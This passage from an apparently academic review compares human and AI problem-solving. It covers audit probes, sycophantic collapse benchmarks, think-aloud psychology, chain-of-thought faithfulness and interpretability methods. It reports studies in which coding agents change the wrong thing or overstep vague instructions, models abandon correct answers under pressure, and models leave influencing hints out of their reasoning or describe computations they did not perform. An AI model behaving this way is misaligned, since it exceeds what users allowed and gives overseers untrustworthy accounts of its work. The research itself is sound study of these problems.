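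Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when an instruction is vague. They took 69 jobs in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and worded each one in 32 ways. The agents asked a clarifying question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the scaffold. When they acted on an instruction that named its target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, that fell to 8.6%. Across all runs, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27% to 46%. (Two of the three models were small ones, so stronger models might do better.)

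How often a model asked depended heavily on the scaffold. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but only 10.5% in OpenCode. An audit score for noticing ambiguity therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold.

### New information partway through

In the mid-task perturbation probe, the auditor supplies new information while the solver is working and scores whether the solver revises its approach or carries on. For example, the auditor could wait until Ada has recommended programme A and then reveal that the groups started on 70 and 60. If she uses the evidence, she should at least reconsider. The auditor could tell other solvers that both groups started on 60, which gives no reason to change. A solver who changed course in both cases might only be reacting to the interruption.

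In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the task. In one group of short tasks, the missing part was the goal. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 when the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths, 0.39 at seven tenths, and 0.40 when it never arrived.

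An agent that doesn't benefit from late information may have done too much work to change course, so an auditor has to interrupt people and machines at comparable points. But no single point is too late for every task. In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tasks, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 without that information. This doesn't fit their claim that clarification past the midpoint is worse than none. They also measured success, which is an output, so an agent could revise its whole approach and still be scored as failing.

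In a separate study, they let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Claude completed 11% of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often does not by itself indicate better performance.

### A challenge to the answer

In the dialogical challenge probe, the auditor disputes the solver's answer partway through the work. The solver scores well if it engages with the substance of the objection, and badly if it simply gives in or produces more reasoning that doesn't address the objection.

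The closest benchmark that Richardson and colleagues cite comes from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team had one language model play a user who defends a false belief with a new argument on every turn. One user insists that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, when the sensors detect metal. The team counted the tested model as having collapsed when it stated the false belief as a general truth.

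On 100 questions with a false assumption, between 25% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of conversations with the four commercial models had collapsed by the fifth turn. By the 25th turn, the figures were 65% and 97%. A few percentage points of this come from conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer. On 100 questions based on a stereotype, the final rates were lower, from 20% to 62%.

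The models often weakened their positions for reasons that had little to do with the objection. They did so on 44.3% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement and 20.0% for bad logical arguments. However, the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have appealed to emotion when the model was already wavering. When a model abandoned the correct position and Tang and colleagues could read its reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases.

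The results also depend on the challenger. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns on 50% of the questions with the adaptive user and on 20% with a fixed script. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for fixing the number of challenges, their content and whether they name an answer, without testing how much those choices affect the results.

The user in this benchmark is always wrong, so a model that started with the right answer and ignored every objection would get a perfect score. The probe therefore also needs correct objections. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges without arguments made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that self-correction outweighed caving when models had room to reason in their replies, and recommends reporting both rates. An auditor who allowed only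 short replies might conclude that a model gives in too easily when it only lacked room to reason.

Richardson and colleagues point out that nobody has tested both people and machines on the benchmarks they cite. Without human scores, it is hard to know whether a collapse rate of 65% differs from people's. Some people would also give in after being contradicted 24 times, perhaps just to end the conversation.

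### Returning without notes

In the sustained-return task, the solver gets the same problem or a related one in a later session, without its stored record of the earlier session. Human solvers would return after weeks or months. The auditor scores whether the solver has carried anything forward, for instance by avoiding an earlier mistake or approaching the problem from a new angle. Richardson and colleagues would run this task first.

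For most deployed models, the result is known in advance. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and random sampling. If the weights are the same in both sessions and the auditor has removed every trace of the earlier session from the input, the second session is just another first attempt. The formative dimension requires that past work change how the solver approaches new problems even without a record, so a model with fixed weights fails by definition. It also fails on temporal extension, which must also persist without a record. Such a model can therefore match people on at most five of the seven features.

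Richardson and colleagues offer a partial answer: weights needn't stay fixed, and some experimental agents update their own as they work. Richardson and colleagues leave these agents unscored until someone tests whether the agents really approach new problems differently. They give no credit to a coding assistant whose developer retrains it every few hours, because the retraining happens separately from the work and uses many people's sessions.

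Taking away the record also affects people and machines differently. A person who loses her notes still has her memory, but an agent's files may be the only memory it has. Richardson and colleagues reply that looking up old solutions only consults a store of traces. That is a reasonable description of using a file of finished answers. But a file might instead contain advice such as "check the starting scores before comparing averages", which would change how the agent approached the next problem. Whether it is fair to remove such a file depends on whether the file counts as part of the solver.

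### How the authors code existing agents

Richardson and colleagues have not run the probes, but they have used published research to code nine kinds of system on the seven features. The systems are: prompting scaffolds from 2022–23, which get a model to reason in steps or criticise its own drafts; reasoning models without tools; debates between several models; a lead agent that assigns work to other agents; coding agents; agents that do research or operate a computer; agents that store memories and skills; agents that modify their own code; and "AI scientists", which propose and rank hypotheses.

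| Feature | Carry it out | Only display it | Lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | All nine | None | None |
| Temporal extension | None | All nine | None |
| Engagement with uncertainty | None | All nine | None |
| Feedback with the medium | Seven | None | Reasoning models, debates |
| Value-laden framing | None | AI scientists | The other eight |
| Social and dialogical accountability | None | Prompting scaffolds, reasoning models, debates, AI scientists | The other five |
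| Formative dimension | None | Coding, memory and self-modifying agents | The other six |

A system "only displays" a feature when its output makes the feature seem present but it isn't. For example, debates between similar models only display accountability, because the models tend to change their answers to agree with each other rather than in response to arguments. Reasoning models get credit for trial and revision only on tasks hard enough to need the written steps.

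The authors often have to judge whether a system carries out a feature or only displays it, and they aren't always consistent. They credit the whole system with trial and revision when a scaffold makes the model try several lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones. But they give no credit for temporal extension even when a scaffold stores what the model learned, because they don't count the notes as part of the solver.

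They also treat framing differently in animals and machines. Their biological example of value-laden framing is natural selection, which determines what makes a good nest site for a swarm. They code it as mere display when AI scientists rank hypotheses by criteria that somebody else fixed in advance, but a swarm doesn't choose its criteria either.

The coding even conflicts with the ill-posed problem probe. Richardson and colleagues hold that a system that declines to answer, or asks the user a question, only displays engagement with uncertainty, because it doesn't keep working on the problem while the answer is unknown. But the probe gives points for holding off on an answer, so a machine that wrote exactly what Ben said could score 6 out of 6 and still be classed as only displaying engagement with uncertainty.

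### Whether conduct is enough

Developers can train a system to produce a better log of steps, as they can train it to do better on the measures in the Process Turing Test. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to seek clarification, which did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) also reports that training improved a model's judgement about when to seek help, and that the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

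Richardson and colleagues would not necessarily see this as cheating. They define their standard by what a solver does, so if training makes an agent ask when it should and use the reply, the agent has improved by that standard. They also make a falsifiable prediction that a system designed to carry out a feature should score higher on the matching probe than the scaffold it replaces, even after controlling for answer quality. This is a reasonable defence of the audit as a test of conduct, but it does not settle what computation produces that conduct.

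The features also come from a particular picture of good human work, one that draws on John Dewey's account of inquiry, Jacques Hadamard's study of how mathematicians invent, Michael Polanyi's work on skills that people can't put into words, and Donald Schön's account of how professionals think as they act. People often don't work that way. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise a rash at a glance, with no trial or revision. Richardson and colleagues could reply that their cycle concerns problems a solver has to work out, and that the swarm and the slime mould show it isn't limited to scholars and artists.

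But even on problems that people have to work out, a high score may not mean that a machine is like them. Many people would probably answer the question about reading programmes the way Ada did. If most of them scored 2 out of 6, a machine that scored 6 would be unlike most people because it inquired better than they did. The auditor needs human scores on the same problems to tell whether a machine is close to an ideal or close to people.

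### When two raters disagree

Scores like these are only useful if different raters would give roughly the same ones. The simplest check is how often two raters agree, but they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

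Tang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each reply had collapsed, and checked it against a person. For the questions with false assumptions, they chose 25 replies that the judge had labelled as collapsed and 25 that it hadn't. Someone labelling these at random would agree with the judge half the time, so *pₑ* is 0.5. The person agreed on 86%, which gives

*κ* = (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72.

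The same 86% agreement can be much less impressive. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts, and each decides that 90 of them only display a feature and 10 carry it out. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the transcripts. If they agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. An audit in which nearly every machine gets the same verdict could easily have a low kappa despite high agreement.

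How researchers treat unclear cases also affects the agreement score. Ji and colleagues had a person check 100 runs in which a language model had judged whether the agent was asking, refusing or putting the job off. The person agreed with the model on 85 and marked seven as unclear. The team reports a kappa of 0.86, which leaves out those seven. Counting them as disagreements would lower it to about 0.77.

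Those raters had fairly easy questions. It is harder to judge whether a solver has engaged with the substance of an objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often bury a correction among phrases that affirm what the user said, so raters who must give the whole reply one label could reasonably disagree. Scoring individual phrases and using stricter definitions would help. *AM-Bench* (2026), for example, counts only explicit requests to the user for something the task needs, and excludes rhetorical questions and expressions of doubt. But raters who follow such a definition can agree that a machine asked a question without knowing whether it would have used the answer.

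## Written reasoning as a record of the process

Richardson and colleagues would score a person's think-aloud transcript and a machine's record of its steps with the same rubric. For a language model, much of that record is its chain of thought. Psychologists have long argued about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. The conditions they worked out for trusting these reports can help us judge whether a chain of thought can be used in the same way as a think-aloud transcript.

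### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon asked people to talk while they solved puzzles, then wrote programs meant to solve them in the same way. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, which is always odd, so R must be odd. A program that tried every possible set of digits would find the answer without working out that R is odd. If a person says "R has to be odd" just after finding T, that counts against the brute-force program and in favour of one that follows the carry.

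*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains when such transcripts are good evidence. According to the paper, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, but they can't report steps that never pass through short-term memory. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7 and has nothing more to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may hold a carried 3, then 315, then 765, and can say each number as it comes up. With practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps, so an expert's transcript can contain less than a beginner's.

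Asking people to say their thoughts out loud slows them down slightly, but asking them to explain those thoughts makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they solve the problem. Leading questions are also risky because a person can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything about it. It is much better evidence if they bring up X themselves.

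When people report their thoughts as they go, their words can match their behaviour very closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card and then followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The result doesn't show how they came up with the rules. Ericsson and Simon treat a report as behaviour, like a response time, which a good model of the person's thinking should be able to reproduce. They don't assume that the report describes anything accurately.

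### Misreporting the causes of a choice

The best-known case against verbal reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). One of its examples is a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. But fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they had got the idea. A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had also watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. They all said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

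Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes in their own experiments. In one, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) doubled from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and instead gave reasons such as their mother using Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a cause tend to name whatever seems plausible. Some of the students' explanations may have been right, though, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue.

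Ericsson and Simon replied that most of this evidence comes from asking people afterward for their reasons. People can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never made that comparison. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step mentioned the hint.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often know what they are attending to and can report intermediate results, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people may guess at causes. So a transcript can be good evidence of a step in a calculation, such as getting 315 on the way to 765, but poor evidence of why somebody chose a pair of stockings.

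### Three claims about a chain of thought

An auditor could use a chain of thought to support three claims: that the text influenced the answer, that the text describes the computation, or that the computation resembles a person's. The text can influence the answer even when the other two claims are false.

Imagine that the shift-and-add machine from the earlier example has nowhere to keep its running total except the page. For 12 × 13, it writes:

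> I multiply the tens and get 96. I add the units and get 144. I add what I carried and get 156.

The wording comes from a stock of schoolbook phrases, and only the numbers depend on the calculation. If somebody changes 96 to 86 before the machine continues, the machine will add 48 and 12 and finish with 146, so the text influences the answer. But the description is false, because the machine never multiplied any tens or carried anything, and its procedure is not the pupil's long multiplication. If it had written "I shift 12 three places and get 96", the description would have been true, but the procedure would still have been unlike the pupil's.

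The example also shows how a chain of thought differs from thinking aloud. A person who stops talking can usually carry on much as before, but a model that stops writing loses the extra forward passes and any intermediate results it could have read back. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like working on paper. A pupil may need rough working to get the answer, but that working may not record why the pupil chose the method.

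### Hints that go unmentioned

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning describes its computation is to add a bias to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the correct option in the worked examples always had the same letter. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning justified those answers on other grounds. Maier's cord experiment found something similar in people.

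Chen and colleagues (2025) used six types of hint to test whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was complete.

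Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged some hints less often than others, and mentioned sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favours a particular answer, in only 53.9% of cases.

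These percentages depend on the scoring method. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06. If a chain of thought contains "the user seems to prefer B" followed by a long argument for B, reasonable scorers could disagree about whether it acknowledges an influence.

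Young also counted keywords, and found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of their final answers. He infers that they recognise the influence and suppress it. But a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, so showing suppression would require evidence that models omit hints more often than other equally important points. The gap still gives auditors a good reason to read the reasoning itself, where the provider makes it available.

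In a hint test, a model may mention a hint simply because it is in the prompt, so an auditor also needs to know how often the model mentions hints that made no difference to its answer. Because the test checks only one cause, chosen by the experimenter, a model that acknowledges the hint could still misdescribe everything else it did.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on prompts with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends each answer with a different argument. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also says yes when the rivers are swapped. It may have been biased towards yes from the start and found reasons afterwards. It may also just have got one of the two questions wrong, so a consistent bias over many pairs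 would be better evidence than a single pair. The paper found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful, though not completely.

People also fail to mention things that influenced their answers. Fewer than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the hint, and nobody in the stocking study mentioned position. The tasks are too different to compare rates directly, but a model's low rate of acknowledgement is a reason to distrust its written reasoning as a description of its process. It isn't a sign that the process differs from a human one.

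### Altering the text

Researchers test whether the written reasoning influences the answer by changing the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, and checked whether Claude models gave a different answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model didn't need that half. If it stays the same after a mistake is added, the model didn't simply follow the text. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the wording must matter apart from its meaning. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

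Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied what this variation depends on. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step (for example, by turning a 2 into a 7), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They then recorded whether the model recovered or followed the error to a wrong answer. They tested three fairly small models, with seven to nine billion weights, on school mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

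| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each cell shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on those tasks in brackets. Each model followed errors more often on the tasks where its ordinary accuracy was lower. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern because it was more accurate on the exam questions than on school mathematics and followed errors less often on them. Jia and Mu treat it as a partial exception because of that lower rate on the exam questions. The DeepSeek model followed errors far less often than Llama did, even on tasks it usually got wrong, which suggests that training matters as well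 as difficulty.

The clearest evidence comes from the exam questions, which all had the same format and the same kinds of altered step. Gemma followed the error 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in the global facts category. The figure for hard reasoning is less certain. People who checked a random sample judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of those cases, compared with 44% by Jia and Mu's own labels. That was still more than the 15% for exam questions and 0% for school mathematics.

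Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of change. The second figure understates how much the type matters, because its effects on different tasks partly cancel out in the total. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements in words. On two other reasoning tasks, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

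When a model recovers from the error, the experiment shows that it didn't depend on the altered step. That doesn't make the text "decorative", as they call it, because the model may redo the calculation in what it writes next and depend on that. A pupil who finds 46 on the page where 36 should be, and works out the product again, hasn't shown that working on paper is useless. Testing whether the model needed to write anything would require making it answer immediately.

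*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test that deletes a reasoning step instead of corrupting it. For three of the four models, deleting a step changed the answer most consistently when the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that mentions "terrible acting but beautiful story". The answer changed in 28% to 35% of such cases. For the fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, it changed in at least 66% of cases on every task, and in all cases when the model only had to judge a review with a single cue.

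The paper takes this to mean that MiniMax depends on its reasoning. But MiniMax also scored 0% when it had to answer without reasoning. If the choice was between positive and negative, random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer in the required format. Deleting part of its reasoning may also have disrupted the format of its answers. A changed answer shows that the deleted text had some effect, but the effect need not come from the meaning of the missing step.

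An auditor who alters a model's written reasoning learns very little about whether it describes the computation, as Jia and Mu say of their own method. A model could have a reliable internal method for school mathematics and describe it accurately, and changing the description would then make no difference. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue more generally that existing faithfulness tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn that, and in one case they found that a model added two numbers by a different method from the one given in its explanation.

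### Comparing a model's text with a person's transcript

Newell and Simon knew every step of their programs because they had written them. When a program's steps matched a person's transcript, they had a specific hypothesis about what the person was doing. An auditor who compares a language model's chain of thought with a person's transcript has no such program for either the model or the person. The two texts could be similar because the processes are similar, or because the model learned how people write about reasoning.

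The second possibility is serious because training data contain so many worked solutions. Developers may also reward a model for each correct step it writes. As Richardson and colleagues point out, this checks the written steps more finely but doesn't reward a model for trying and abandoning alternatives. Such training could make a chain of thought read more like a textbook than like somebody thinking aloud, who might say "no, that can't be right" and start again.

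Ericsson and Simon's reason for trusting reports doesn't carry over either. They had a theory of which thoughts reach short-term memory and why people can put those into words. No equally well-supported theory explains which parts of a network's computation end up in its text. If a model writes "12 × 3 = 36", the text doesn't show how the model got 36, any more than an adult's "seven" shows how they added 3 and 4.

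An auditor can still treat the chain of thought as behaviour, which is how Ericsson and Simon treated think-aloud reports. If a model writes that it carries digits, the auditor could treat that as a hypothesis and work out what a solver who carries would write, where that solver would make mistakes, and how a wrong carry would affect the later digits. If the model's text and answers didn't match these predictions, that would count against the hypothesis.

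Researchers could use the same approach to compare models with people directly, by giving both the same half-finished solution with one wrong step and asking them to complete it. Jia and Mu didn't test people, who might also follow a wrong step more often on a hard problem because they are less able to spot it. Comparing which wrong steps people and models follow would be more informative than comparing how often they do. In 27 × 14, a pupil who checks only the last digit of each line would catch a change from 108 to 107 but miss a change from 108 to 118. A model that caught and missed the same errors over many such problems might be checking its work in a similar way, whatever it wrote about its checking.

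## Inspecting and altering the model's internal computation

Newell and Simon wrote the steps of their programs themselves. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, explains that a language model instead learns its strategies during training, and that its developers can't simply read them off. But researchers can record everything the network computes. They can also change a number partway through the computation and see what happens to the answer, which they can hardly ever do with a person. They can therefore test claims about a model's algorithm much more directly than they could from its behaviour or written reasoning.

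Researchers can read information out of the activations, trace which parts of the network contribute to an answer, or alter the activations. Each method supports a stronger conclusion than the one before.

### Reading information out of activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents whether a sum involves carrying. The auditor runs the model on a few thousand sums, records the activations at the equals sign in one layer, and labels each record "carry" or "no carry". A simple probe learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts "carry" if the total is above some threshold. If the probe is right on 98% of sums outside its training set, the activations contain the information.

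A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. The activations for 36 + 59 probably contain the digits 6 and 9, so a powerful enough probe could add them itself and detect a carry that the model never computed. For this reason, researchers often use simple probes or check how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success with the real labels means little. Even a simple probe may detect a by-product of the model's computation that doesn't contribute to the answer.

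Researchers have to remove or change information in a network to find out whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment that erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had relied on that information.

The same information can also matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages. They could read the word "Spanish" from the activations about equally often whatever the task. They then overwrote it with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour". But when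 asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A probe would have found "Spanish" in both cases and missed this difference. The model must have used information about the language to continue the passage, so it presumably also represents the language somewhere else. If changing one representation has no effect, that shows only that the model didn't rely on that representation for that task.

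### Tracing which parts contribute

A circuit is the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour. Researchers can look for one by switching off parts of the network and seeing which removals change the answer. But a list of important parts doesn't explain what they do, and single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable substitute for some of the network's components. They call the result a replacement model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each, such as numbers that end in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributed to the next. Following the strongest links back from the answer suggests a series of steps.

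The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The researchers can add a correction for whatever the replacement model gets wrong on a prompt, but nobody can interpret that correction, and it could contain an important step. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis. They test it by suppressing or boosting a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

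Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the method may work more often on prompts with simple, separable steps. The published graphs are therefore weak evidence that the model usually works in such steps.

### Swapping states between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a large network to the weather, which also involves a huge number of small interacting variables. Forecasters can talk about a cold front instead of individual air molecules because changes to the front have predictable effects. Under the theory, changes to an algorithm attributed to a network must also have predictable effects. The paper warns that without a requirement like this,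 researchers may tell "just-so" stories unrelated to the network's workings.

Here is a small example. A network adds three numbers, and an auditor suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

*s* = *x* + *y*, then answer = *s* + *z*.

The auditor also guesses which activations hold *s*. To test this, the auditor runs the network on 4, 5 and 9 and saves those activations. The auditor then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, replacing the same activations with the saved ones partway through. The output should depend on what the copied activations hold.

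| What the copied activations hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + (5 + 9) = 15 |
| The first number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished total | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

If the network outputs 12, the auditor's guess has passed one test. The auditor then repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If 940 of 1,000 pairs match, the accuracy is 94%.

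The choice of pairs matters. If the saved activations had come from 4, 5 and 6, the predictions in the first two rows of the table would both have been 12, and the swap couldn't have distinguished the two orders of addition.

A high score is better evidence than a successful probe because the rest of the network has to use the copied activations as the sum of the first two numbers. But it doesn't show how the network got 9 from 4 and 5. The network might have looked the answer up, counted, or used a method no person would think of. The auditor could propose a more detailed algorithm for that step and test it in the same way. Strong equivalence requires the match to continue down to the architecture's basic operations, so testing *s* alone can't establish it.

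### Fitting an algorithm that isn't there

In a large network, a variable like *s* is often spread over many neurons that also hold other things. Researchers deal with this by using an alignment map, a reversible function *φ* that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and then convert back:

new activations = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(original activations), with some coordinates taken from *φ*(saved activations)).

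Researchers usually don't know the right map in advance, so they train one, adjusting it to make the altered runs agree with the proposed algorithm as often as possible. A map with enough freedom could produce the agreement by itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that a layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and that every possible output results from some setting of those activations. A complicated enough map can then work out the original input, calculate what the algorithm would output, and choose activations that make the network produce it. In the three-number example, such a map could make it look as though the network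 added the last two numbers first, whatever it actually did.

They also showed that this can happen in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses a name by checking the order of the names. With a flexible map, this algorithm fitted untrained language models with 100% accuracy. It also fitted trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well.

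When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which do little more than rotate the activations, the results were more sensible, with the fit improving during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. That is a reason to prefer linear maps, but they say they can't formally justify the preference. Evidence is growing that networks store some information in non-linear ways, and a linear map would miss it. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so it too may have been adding something of its own.

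An experiment by Sutter and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low because it had learned those names rather than a general feature of the model. An auditor should therefore test a map on new kinds of input as well as on new examples of the same kind. It also makes sense to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If an algorithm scores 95% on the trained model and 94% on the untrained one, the result is almost no evidence of what the model learned. Sutter and colleagues also discuss reporting how accuracy depends on the map's complexity, an idea from earlier arguments about probes.

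More than one explanation can fit even a tiny network. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the swap test on the same network. Anderson had argued that behaviour can't determine the mental process behind it, and Méloux and colleagues met a similar problem even though they could inspect the whole mechanism.

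Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it makes correct predictions and lets people control the system. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it is less helpful to an auditor if people use one of the algorithms that pass the tests and not another. The auditor can still rule out the algorithms that fail and rely on anything that all the remaining ones share.

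### How language models add

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer must end in 5. Suppose the first path narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97. Only 95 in that range ends in 5, so the model can combine the two results without carrying a digit.

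But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this with well-documented cases in which people give fictitious accounts of their own thinking. A simple explanation is that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Textbooks explain addition by carrying, so a model trained on them will too. But training the model to predict the answers to sums rewards any computation that gets them right.

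If the model uses the two-path method and its rough estimate is wrong, its answer should still end in the right digit but be too high or too low by ten, giving 105 or 85 instead of 95. A pupil who forgets to carry would also answer 85, but that mistake can't produce 105.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a different mechanism in 2025, in three mid-sized open models. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on several dials. One dial goes round once every ten numbers, so each step is 36 degrees and the position gives the last digit. On this dial, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position for 5. A network can do this with multiplication and subtraction, because

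cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

and there is a similar rule for the sine. Another dial goes round once every hundred numbers. Its steps are only 3.6 degrees, so a slightly inaccurate reading would give the rough size of the answer but not the last digit.

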